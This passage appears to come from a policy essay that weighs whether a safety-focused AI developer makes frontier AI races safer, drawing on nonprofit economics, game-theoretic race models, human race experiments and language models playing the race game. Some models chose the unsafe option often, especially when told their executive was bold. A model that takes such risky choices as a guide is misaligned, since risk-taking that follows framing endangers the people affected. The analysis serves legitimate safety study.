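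Trust also attracts people who want to exploit it. Burton Weisbrod called profit-seeking firms that adopt nonprofit status *for-profits in disguise*. Suppose sincere nonprofits provide good care, worth 120 to a buyer, and disguised ones provide poor care, worth 60. An uninformed buyer who pays 100 at a randomly chosen nonprofit gains on average only if more than two thirds of nonprofits are sincere. Below that share, the buyer would do better to pay 60 for care known to be poor.

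Hirth therefore considered how strictly the government enforces the ban on distributing profit. With strict enforcement, uninformed buyers go to nonprofits, where they pay more and get better care. With weaker enforcement, nonprofit status is a reliable signal only under certain conditions, or not at all. When it is reliable, sincere nonprofits can raise quality both at for-profits disguised as nonprofits and at ordinary for-profits.

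Brhlíková's empirical objection is that poorly informed people do not seem to choose nonprofits more often, though the mechanism requires it. The mechanism also depends on everybody wanting good quality. Hirth sketched a market where all buyers can judge quality but differ in how much they want. Nonprofits then take one part of the market and for-profits take the rest, and if the nonprofits closed, for-profits would supply the same range of quality. Brhlíková replies that they might not if high quality is expensive to produce. In either case, the nonprofits serve a group of customers without disciplining the for-profits.

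### What nonprofits try to achieve

Hirth's sincere nonprofits provide good care, but economists disagree about what real nonprofits aim for. Joseph Newhouse (1970) modelled a hospital that aims for quantity and quality in its own services and has to break even. It can use income from profitable services, such as heart surgery, to pay for loss-making ones, such as emergency psychiatry. If for-profit neighbours take the profitable patients, it has to compete for them and cut loss-making services, so it behaves more like a for-profit even though its aims have not changed.

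Weisbrod (1988) proposed that nonprofits care about the total service a community receives, so a nonprofit hospital would do more for psychiatric patients if for-profits neglected them. Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch (1973) proposed instead that doctors control a nonprofit hospital and run it to maximise their own incomes. The hospital would then act much like a for-profit, whatever kind of hospitals were nearby.

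Darius Lakdawalla and Tomas Philipson argued that for-profits are the marginal firms, the ones that enter or leave when the market changes. In their theory, nonprofits depend on scarce donations or altruistic founders, who are also scarce, and for-profits meet the remaining demand. If the government provides more care, for-profit output falls by the same amount.

| Theory | Nonprofit's services as the for-profit share grows | For-profits as their share grows |
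|---|---|---|
| Newhouse: own output and quality | More profitable services, fewer unprofitable ones | Higher profit margins |
| Weisbrod: the community's total service | More unprofitable services, perhaps also more profitable ones to fund them | Probably higher margins |
| Pauly and Redisch: doctors' income | No change | No change in margins |
| Hirth: some sincere, some in disguise | Depends on the mix of the two | Higher margins, and lower quality if sincere nonprofits become too few |
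| Lakdawalla and Philipson: for-profits are marginal | No change | They respond to demand and costs, not to the nonprofits' example |

Under Newhouse's theory, for-profits earn higher margins when they face fewer hospitals that aim for output, because those hospitals keep expanding after a profit-seeker would have stopped, taking business from their rivals. Horwitz and Nichols do not make a separate prediction about margins for Weisbrod's theory, but the same reasoning should apply.

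Horwitz and Nichols found that American hospitals fitted Newhouse's or Hirth's theory best. Malani and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and also leaned towards theories based on altruism, but found that very few of the studies could be used to distinguish between the theories. Lakdawalla and Philipson's theory is the least plausible for frontier AI. It assumes an unlimited supply of profit-seeking entrepreneurs, as Horwitz and Nichols point out, but very few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

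The difference between Newhouse and Weisbrod matters for the race to the top. A developer of Newhouse's kind wants to build excellent, careful models itself, whereas one of Weisbrod's kind wants all models to be safe, whoever builds them, and would give up its place at the frontier if doing so lowered the total risk. Similarly, Malani and colleagues argue that a truly altruistic hospital would not care whether it or another hospital treated the patients. The two kinds of developer could describe their missions in the same words and behave identically until staying at the frontier conflicted with reducing risk.

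Founders and employees who own shares in an AI company and have a large say in running it are in a similar position to the doctors in Pauly and Redisch's theory. They may sincerely believe in the mission and still favour decisions that make them richer.

### Which kinds of AI safety buyers would pay to trust

The trust theory applies to quality that buyers want but cannot check. Much of what people want from an AI model is easy to check, including its speed and whether its code runs. Outside testers can also inform every customer at once by publishing their results, which is harder with thousands of local nursing homes.

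Rare failures are harder to detect. If a model deletes important files once in 100,000 tasks, a company that tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing this. If the company then runs a million tasks, it should expect about ten such failures. Customers also can't easily see how well a developer protects their data, or whether it dropped a safety test to meet a deadline. They have a selfish reason to pay a developer they trust on these matters, so Hirth's mechanism could apply.

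Customers also can't see how well a developer prevents strangers from using its model to design a weapon, or how carefully it controls unreleased models. But the harm from these dangers would fall mostly on other people, so customers would pay little for the precautions even if they trusted the developer completely.

If only some customers care about such dangers, a trusted developer could even make its rivals worse by drawing those customers away. The nonprofit that wanted many customers had this effect in the earlier quality model. In Hirth's model, for-profits improve only because the customers who stay with them are better informed and still want quality.

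### Whether a public benefit corporation is a good enough signal

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a nonprofit is trustworthy because the entrepreneur who runs it can take profits only as perks, and a dollar of perks is worth less to them than a dollar of cash (d < 1). The owners of a public benefit corporation can take profits as cash (d = 1), so they gain as much from cutting hidden quality as they would in an ordinary company.

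The owners may still choose not to cut quality. If the owner of the for-profit in the earlier example minds each unit of lost quality a third as much as the buyer does, that owner chooses e = 1, as the nonprofit does. Good motives can therefore replace the legal restraint, but buyers cannot see motives, and an insincere owner could adopt the same corporate form at little cost. Anthropic and OpenAI share the form, so it does not help a customer choose between them.

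*The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) offers some evidence against insisting on a legal ban. It points out that many businesses with a social purpose are for-profits, including Compartamos and BancoSol, which have expanded access to capital in developing countries. These companies show that a firm can pursue a social purpose while paying its investors, but not that customers can tell which for-profits are sincere.

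Nonprofit status is an imperfect guarantee as well. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2026), in *Control Without Ownership*, describe nonprofit governance as relatively weak, with decision-makers' rewards less aligned with the firm's goals than at for-profits. A ban on distributing profit removes one reason to betray the mission but doesn't give managers a reason to pursue it. Still, *Constraining Managers Without Owners* found that stronger state rules against distributing profit were associated with higher charitable spending by American nonprofits. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the strength of the rules matters.

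Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a better candidate for a signal than the company's corporate form, but the founders and employees can probably overrule the trust, which weakens the signal. A careful customer should give the trust some weight, though much less than they would give a strictly enforced ban on taking profits. Refusing a lucrative release on safety grounds would be a more convincing signal, because imitating it would be expensive for a company that cared only about profit.

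Hirth's mechanism also gives a reason to stay near the frontier, because a trusted seller changes its rivals' incentives only if it draws many customers away from them. Suppose a business would pay 5 extra per task for a developer it trusts. It will still choose a less trusted rival whose model does work worth 20 more per task at the same price. A trusted developer therefore does not need the best model, but its model must be close enough in capability that customers' trust outweighs the difference.

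## Models of AI races in which one developer holds back

The models of price and quality leave out two important features of frontier AI. A catastrophe would harm every firm, not only the one that caused it, so even a selfish firm has some reason to want careful rivals. And the first firm to build a very powerful system may win a prize that its rivals cannot share. Models of AI races include both features, which makes them the most relevant theory on whether one more strong competitor does more harm than good. But nearly all of them give every developer the same aim, so they are more useful for studying restraint than the effects of a developer's mission.

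### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, so e measures how much a team minds losing.

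Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. It also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and cause a disaster half the time. Three teams choose 1/3, and the probability of disaster rises to 67%.

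Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same aim, but it is easy to re-solve their game with one team that always chooses full safety. If that team replaces one of two ordinary teams, the other raises its safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the probability of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The careful team is slow, so its rival can be more careful and still win two races in three. If the careful team instead joins two ordinary teams as a third competitor, the probability of disaster stays at almost exactly 50%.

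### Li Gan's model of a three-way race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The safety share is fixed at 5%, and each developer chooses how much goes to capabilities research. Stronger models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time, so going slower reduces the danger. A year of safety research removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later stage.

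The central inputs are assumptions. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Each developer maximises

e^(−(H₁ + … + H_N)/N) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp).

The first factor is the probability that nobody causes a catastrophe. H is the *cumulative hazard* of one developer's research, and N is the number of developers. An average H of 1.39 corresponds to the 75% probability. The second factor discounts for delay, where T is the month in which the developer reaches the end and r is its monthly discount rate. The last factor is the value of reaching the end, which is a fixed value B plus a prize Π that the developer wins with probability p. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies the odds of beating it to the prize by e^κ, so speed matters more when κ is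 larger.

Now suppose one developer cuts its research by enough to arrive a month later. Let V be the resulting fall in its own cumulative hazard. The average across the industry falls by only V/N. In exchange, the developer loses r by waiting and κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB). Developers stop adjusting when the benefit equals the loss. Multiplying both by N gives the racing condition:

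V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month. The ordinary loss from waiting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. A developer will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers its cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

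A *common rule* is a limit on the speed of development that binds every developer equally. Such a rule doesn't change anyone's odds of winning, and the industry takes the whole hazard into account, so the condition is V = r. If the developers chose the rule to maximise their joint payoff, they would cut research to 0.06% of compute, the period would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

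Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on research, and then chose the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. The 7.5 points therefore don't measure how fierce competition is or show that developers actually race this hard. Given the other assumptions, the calculation shows that impatience and the shared hazard are far too weak to explain such fast racing.

### One of three holds back

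To test unilateral restraint, Gan fixed one developer's research at 0.06% of compute, the share under the common rule, and let the other two respond. They cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. When the first developer instead kept its research at 10% of compute, its rivals chose 46% and the probability fell only to 68%.

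Most of this improvement comes directly from the developer that holds back. If its rivals had carried on at 50%, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%, because one of three sources of danger would have almost disappeared. The restraint also leads the rivals to cut from 50% to 35%, but this lowers the probability by only about four more points. Research has diminishing returns in the model, so the cut delays them by only about two months.

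The rivals slow down because each one's chance of the prize rises from a third to almost a half. That gives them more to lose from a catastrophe, and another month's lead adds slightly less relative to what they already expect to win. But restraint can also make rivals speed up. Gan proved that when one developer holds back slightly, the others slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With three developers, this means that a developer's expected prize must be more than half of everything it has at stake for the rivals to slow down. In the calibration it is exactly half, so slight restraint by one developer doesn't change the others' pace. The expected prize must be more than two thirds of the total with four developers, and more than three quarters with five. With only two developers, the rival always slows down, because it now has a comfortable lead. With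 many, one developer's restraint can make the contest among the rest closer, so a month's lead matters more.

A companion paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), compares pauses in a race between countries. In its model, a two-year pause by both sides cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 6.7%. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after 12 months.

None of the developers in Gan's model has a safety mission. The closest case is a variant in which each developer fully counts the hazard its own research adds but still wants the prize. If all three do this, research falls to 3.1% of compute and the probability of catastrophe falls to 33%. The same equations imply that if only one did, it would cut its research to roughly 1% of compute and finish about two years after its rivals. The probability of catastrophe would then be between 57% and 65%, the figures Gan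 gives for restraint to 0.06% and to 5% of compute. This counts against the argument that a safety-focused developer has to stay at the frontier, because in this model a developer that fully counted the danger it created would fall far behind.

### The cost of one more competitor

Gan also varied the number of developers. When two developers race, they spend 11% of compute on research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the figures are 50% and 75%. With four or five, developers spend 95% of compute on research, the most the model allows, and the probability is 81%.

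| Industry | Research share of the racing developers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 11% | 53% |
| Three developers, one almost stops | 35% | 57% |
| Three developers, one stays at 10% | 46% | 68% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Three developers race and spend 25% of compute on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

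Gan does not compare the 53% with the 57%, but the comparison is directly relevant to the case for Anthropic. An industry with two careless developers is slightly safer than one with the same two plus a third developer that does almost no research. The difference in safety is much larger if the third developer stays closer to the frontier.

The comparison depends on how the model divides hazard among developers. In the main version, each of N developers contributes 1/N of the total, so two developers at a given research share are together as dangerous as three. This isolates the effect of competition, but it also means that adding a third developer reduces the danger from the other two. Gan gives a second version in which every developer carries the same fixed hazard, regardless of their number. In that version, two racing developers have a research share of about 34% of compute, and the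 probability of catastrophe is about 55%. This is still just below 57%. The two probabilities are close, as expected, because a developer that has almost stopped has nearly the same effect as no developer.

The result is much more favorable to a careful developer if another developer would otherwise have taken its place. The comparison is then with three racing developers, and holding back cuts the probability from 75% to 57%. But if only OpenAI and Google would have carried on without Anthropic, the result counts against Anthropic's entry.

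The model leaves out the influence that the race to the top relies on, because rivals in it cannot copy a safety practice or lose a recruit to a more responsible company. But it does allow a rough estimate of how strong that influence would have to be. If all three developers raised the share of compute they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A third developer that persuaded the whole industry to make the same increase would thus roughly make up for the harm of its own entry.

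Better methods could do more. If safety research became twice as productive for everyone, the probability of disaster with three racing developers would be 44%, compared with 53% for two developers using the old methods. If it became only 50% more productive, the probability with three would be 59%, still higher than with two. In both cases developers respond to the lower danger by racing faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. So the race to the top could justify a third competitor only if its effects on safety were very large. A breakthrough in alignment that every developer adopted might be enough, but a few published policies would probably fall far short.

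### Promises about safety that leave speed alone

In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits but not the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speed as before. It can reduce risk only by increasing or improving safety work. In Gan's model, even if the accord led every developer to devote 25% of its compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. Making the accord's terms law wouldn't slow the race either, because each developer could still choose its own speed. Gan did not model how well the audits would work, and an audit that stopped a dangerous release could have benefits that the model leaves out.

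Developers would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published all their capability research immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's work would advance a frontier they all shared, so each would weigh the whole hazard against what it would itself lose by waiting, as it would under a common rule. This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's early policy of generally not publishing such research. Full publication works only if every developer takes part without delay, because one that withheld some findings would regain a reason to race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published research.

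### How much depends on the assumed danger

The 75% probability is at the high end of expert opinion, so Gan repeated the main calculations with 25%. At 25%, a racing developer accepts a month's delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by 1.7%, instead of 8.3%. A common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, still a large improvement but much smaller than the fall from 75% to 6%. If one developer restrained itself to the common-rule share and its rivals did not react, the probability would be about 18%.

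The contest for the prize also explains less of the danger in this case. Gan measured the contest's effect by removing it and the shared-hazard problem in both orders and averaging the results. By this measure, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule when the danger is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. When the danger is below about 12%, the shared hazard and the disadvantage of waiting are enough to make developers spend more than half their compute on research, even without a prize.

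Gan lists other limits. Each developer picks one research share for the whole period, so nobody can respond when a rival slows down halfway through. The payoff leaves out revenue from customers and the losses a catastrophe would impose on the rest of the world. Counting those losses would make a common rule more valuable. Letting developers react to one another could make restraint work much better or much worse.

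### When firms can watch and respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change the speed of their AI development at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

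The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, which summarises how much the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, it has two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1. Below 0.5, the firms will not both keep to the safe pace, because racing is worth more to them than safety. Above 1, constant racing by both is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both keep to the safe pace. Both would be better off at the safe pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

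In this middle range, restraint can succeed or fail depending on the rival's strategy. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival is willing to pace, the leader slows down, the rival catches up, and both then stay at the safe speed. If the rival will race regardless, pausing lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5% and achieves only a short period of safety. A developer known for its caution might help by changing what its rival expects, though the model doesn't cover how firms move from one equilibrium to the other.

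The model supports a frontier position better than the models of quality did, because risk depends only on the firm that is ahead. A follower that slows down does not reduce the danger and may increase it, since a leader willing to wait would have to wait longer and may decide to race instead. But a developer that wants to lead in order to slow everybody down must first take the lead, which adds to the danger if it pushes the frontier further above the safety threshold. If the frontier gets too far above the threshold, even the leader in the pacing equilibrium keeps racing.

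Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L before it deploys a model, it can race unnoticed and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. At moderate risk, firms can sustain pacing only if L is short enough, while at very high risk they can sustain it however long L is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, track their internal progress.

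Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their game with two teams and the values used earlier, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know each other's capabilities. Each team decides only once, so the leading team can use the information only to work out how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. When firms can keep watching each other and respond, the information also makes it less profitable to break an understanding between them. The AI industry seems closer to this second situation, since companies release models every few months and react to one another's releases.

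Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model maximise profit, but Fudenberg and Koh remark that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm a disaster does to society. They do not work out what happens if only one firm cares, which is the case that matters for the race to the top. The benefit could be small in that case, because if two firms are level and only the careful one slows down, the other advances the frontier as fast as before.

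Trust has a more precise role in an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In that model, a firm that stops can never start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If trust is low, both firms always race until disaster. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. A safety-focused developer could therefore help by convincing its rivals that it would stop if they did. Its published commitments would then matter as evidence of what it would do, even if no rival copied them. By the same reasoning, a company that drops such a commitment under pressure could do more harm than one that never made it.

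Better monitoring does not always help in this model. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can give each firm a reason to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once. If detection becomes faster still, that equilibrium returns.

### Public firms and careful entrants

A few models include a developer with a different aim. The oldest, from Delbono and Denicolò's *Regulating Innovative Activity* (1991), is about innovation in general and does not include catastrophe. In it, two private firms in a winner-takes-all race spend too much because they duplicate each other's work. If a public firm replaces one of them, both firms invest less than the two private firms did. Innovation arrives later on average, but society is better off. The mission-driven firm does slow its rival in this race, but the result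 does not cover a public firm that enters as an extra competitor. It also depends on the details of the race, since in some other models the public firm spends more on research than is good for society.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to the question about Anthropic. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and the race becomes faster and more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. This could explain, without assuming hypocrisy, why some company leaders warn about AI and build it anyway.

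Some results from the same model favour a careful developer. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly and investing in safety leads its competitors to slow down too. A government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could likewise make private developers more careful, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such an entrant can improve welfare in some environments. A government project also has funding that does not depend on winning customers, so its commitment to go slowly is easier to believe than that of a company with shareholders.

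Firms may, however, have commercial reasons to prevent ordinary accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. Mistakes like bad legal advice cost these businesses money. A business that makes its system safer lowers its own costs and takes sales from the others, so competition leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. This happens even though all the firms want only profit and none sets an example for the others.

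The company that builds the underlying AI model has weaker incentives to make it safe. Its safety work benefits every business that uses the model, but its fees recover only part of that benefit, so it may invest too little. A developer that cared about safety for its own sake could correct this underinvestment. Tsoy's main model includes only one such company and excludes catastrophic risks, so it supports the case for a mission-driven developer investing in the safety of its own product, but not the claim that this investment would make a rival's product safer.

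## Experiments with people playing an AI race

The race models assume that each competitor works out its best response. To see what people actually do, Fernández Domingos and Han paid pairs of strangers to race each other online (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). Each player played a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

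The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The probability of this loss was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 90%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but a player who finished behind faced none.

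Two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. In the riskier versions, a pair could therefore expect to earn more by always choosing Safe, although Unsafe always paid more within a single round.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had expected safer play at 90%. The researchers also measured each person's willingness to take risks with a choice between six gambles, but this did not predict how people played the race.

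The researchers added the 10% version later, and people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in it. The difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that accounted for players' backgrounds and for their playing in pairs. The three versions also ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. So the evidence that people responded to the level of risk at all is weak. If AI developers behaved the same way, learning that the danger was greater than they had thought might not slow them much.

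### Copying a rival's last move

After these results, the researchers looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice in the fullest regressions (coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. The estimated effect was larger among players who had just chosen Unsafe, but the difference between the two groups was uncertain.

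This is encouraging for the race to the top, because it suggests that a rival who plays safely gets safer play in return. But the size of the effect depends on the statistical method. The coefficient falls to 0.28 in the researchers' preplanned regression, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout the race. That raises the odds by only a third and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger estimate may therefore reflect the difference between risky pairs and cautious ones. The smaller estimate could also be too low, since two players who copy each other's Unsafe choices will become a risky pair.

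Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading either number as the effect of one move on the next, because every choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to control one player's moves.

### Falling behind

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the regression left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates had the opposite sign, so players who were further ahead took slightly more risk.

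It is also unclear why a player who was behind would take more risk. Everyone moves at least one step per round, and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so

distance behind = (rival's Unsafe choices − own Unsafe choices)/2.

A player who is one step behind has always faced a rival who chose Unsafe two more times than they did. If that player chooses Unsafe, the reason may be fear of losing or retaliation for earlier rounds. Money could also be a reason. Only the winner or tied players can suffer a setback, so a player with little hope of catching up can choose Unsafe for the extra pay at almost no risk.

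Taken at face value, the two findings have opposite implications for a mission-driven developer such as Anthropic, which wants to be both careful and ahead. Players were more careful when a rival was careful, but took more risks when a rival pulled ahead. The estimates suggest that players would choose Unsafe about as often against a rival who is two steps ahead and has just chosen Safe as against a rival who is level with them and has just chosen Unsafe.

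In this game, however, a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the other player. An AI company might lead because it has better researchers or more chips, and the experiment can't show how rivals would respond to such a leader.

### What the game leaves out

In the experiment, a player who chooses Unsafe risks only their own money. A rival's Safe choice makes the race easier for the other player to win and adds 0.4 units to that player's pay for the round, but it doesn't protect them from any danger. An AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and the public, which could make people more grateful for a competitor's caution or more tempted to leave the caution to the competitor.

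The stakes were also small, and the players made quick decisions alone. An AI company has a board, investors and employees who may disagree about safety, and its decisions can involve billions of dollars. I expect the urge to respond in kind to a rival to matter less in such a company than between two strangers, though the company could behave similarly out of careful calculation.

The game has no customers, recruits or regulators either, so most of the channels Anthropic relies on to influence rivals are missing. Players can imitate a rival's choice, but they can't invent a safety method that makes Safe cheaper for everyone.

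The players also could not talk to each other, which may matter a great deal. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated game with an AI chatbot in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. One chat before play began raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%. AI companies often make public statements about safety, so a race without communication may understate how far they could coordinate.

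### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race, each against copies of itself. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human players, then estimated which facts about the race best predicted later choices.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of later choices |
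|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single strong predictor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

In predictions of people's choices, the rival's last choice carried 48% of the weight, which fits the earlier finding about copying. But the predictions were only slightly better than guessing, so they leave most of what people did unexplained.

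Some models responded to the level of risk much more than people did. Gemini-3-Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, and did so 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at low risk and almost never did at high risk. It was racing a copy of itself, and both copies responded to risk in the same way, so its rival's last choice appeared to predict its own even though the level of risk explained both. A race between copies of one model therefore can't show how that model would treat a more careful competitor.

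People also played in much more varied ways than Claude Opus 5. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns and found all eleven in the human players' races, but only two in Claude Opus 5's.

The share of unsafe choices showed no clear trend across races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of adding a competitor, because the payoffs also changed. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned a third of a unit per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 units per round in a group of five.

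In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which resembles the human fear of falling behind. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%. Instructions had a far larger effect than position in the race. Telling a model that its company's executive was bold instead of cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

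Language models playing the race may also understand it poorly. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers told a different story around the same rules. The experiments with language models are therefore weak evidence about how AI companies would behave, and they don't settle whether a third or fourth competitor makes a race more dangerous.

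### Facing a player who is always safe

The closest test of the race to the top would fix one player as always safe and measure how the others respond. Neither race experiment did this, but the payoffs show what a player who cared only about money should do. As Fernández Domingos and Han point out, a rival can beat an always-safe player by choosing Unsafe once and Safe from then on, finishing half a step ahead. In a race of nine rounds, the rival's expected earnings are:

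| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

When the risk is high, the rival should play safely in eight out of nine rounds. This matches the prediction, described by UChicago Harris, that one firm's credible commitment to caution makes its competitors more careful. But the always-safe player loses the prize and earns less than 9 units. A company in that position could improve its rival's conduct for a while but would struggle to keep its investors.

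In the four-strategy model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their results, starting with Safe and then copying the rival is the only stable strategy when the maximum risk is 90%. Always playing Safe is never stable. But a mission-driven developer would defeat its purpose if it became careless whenever a rival did.

*Suckers or Saviors* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) reviews older two-player experiments with other games, in which people usually exploited partners who cooperated unconditionally. In one from 1965, unconditional cooperation worked at first, but players who realised that their partner would never retaliate tended to stop cooperating.

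Weber and Murnighan thought larger groups might behave differently, because one person's steady example could change what the others saw as normal. They put students into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, a student could keep 60 units or give them up so that all four members received 40 each. In some groups, one member secretly worked for the researchers and gave in every round. Players were identified by number, and everyone could see what each one had done.

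In groups where one member always gave, the other members gave in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds on average, compared with 6.95 in ordinary groups. In the last five rounds, when selfish players have the least reason to give, the other members gave 65% of the time, compared with 36% in ordinary groups. This is the best experimental evidence that one unconditional cooperator can improve others' behaviour.

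However, the experiment had only 48 students. The researchers also left out one ordinary group because a student in it had chosen to give every time in the first 18 rounds. Counting it as an ordinary group would roughly halve the difference. But its other members gave almost every time, as the theory predicts when somebody sets a steady example.

A more recent experiment found no such effect. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*) put three people in a group with a computer player that always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average. The computer player's strategy made no significant difference to how much people gave, and giving declined over the ten rounds in every version.

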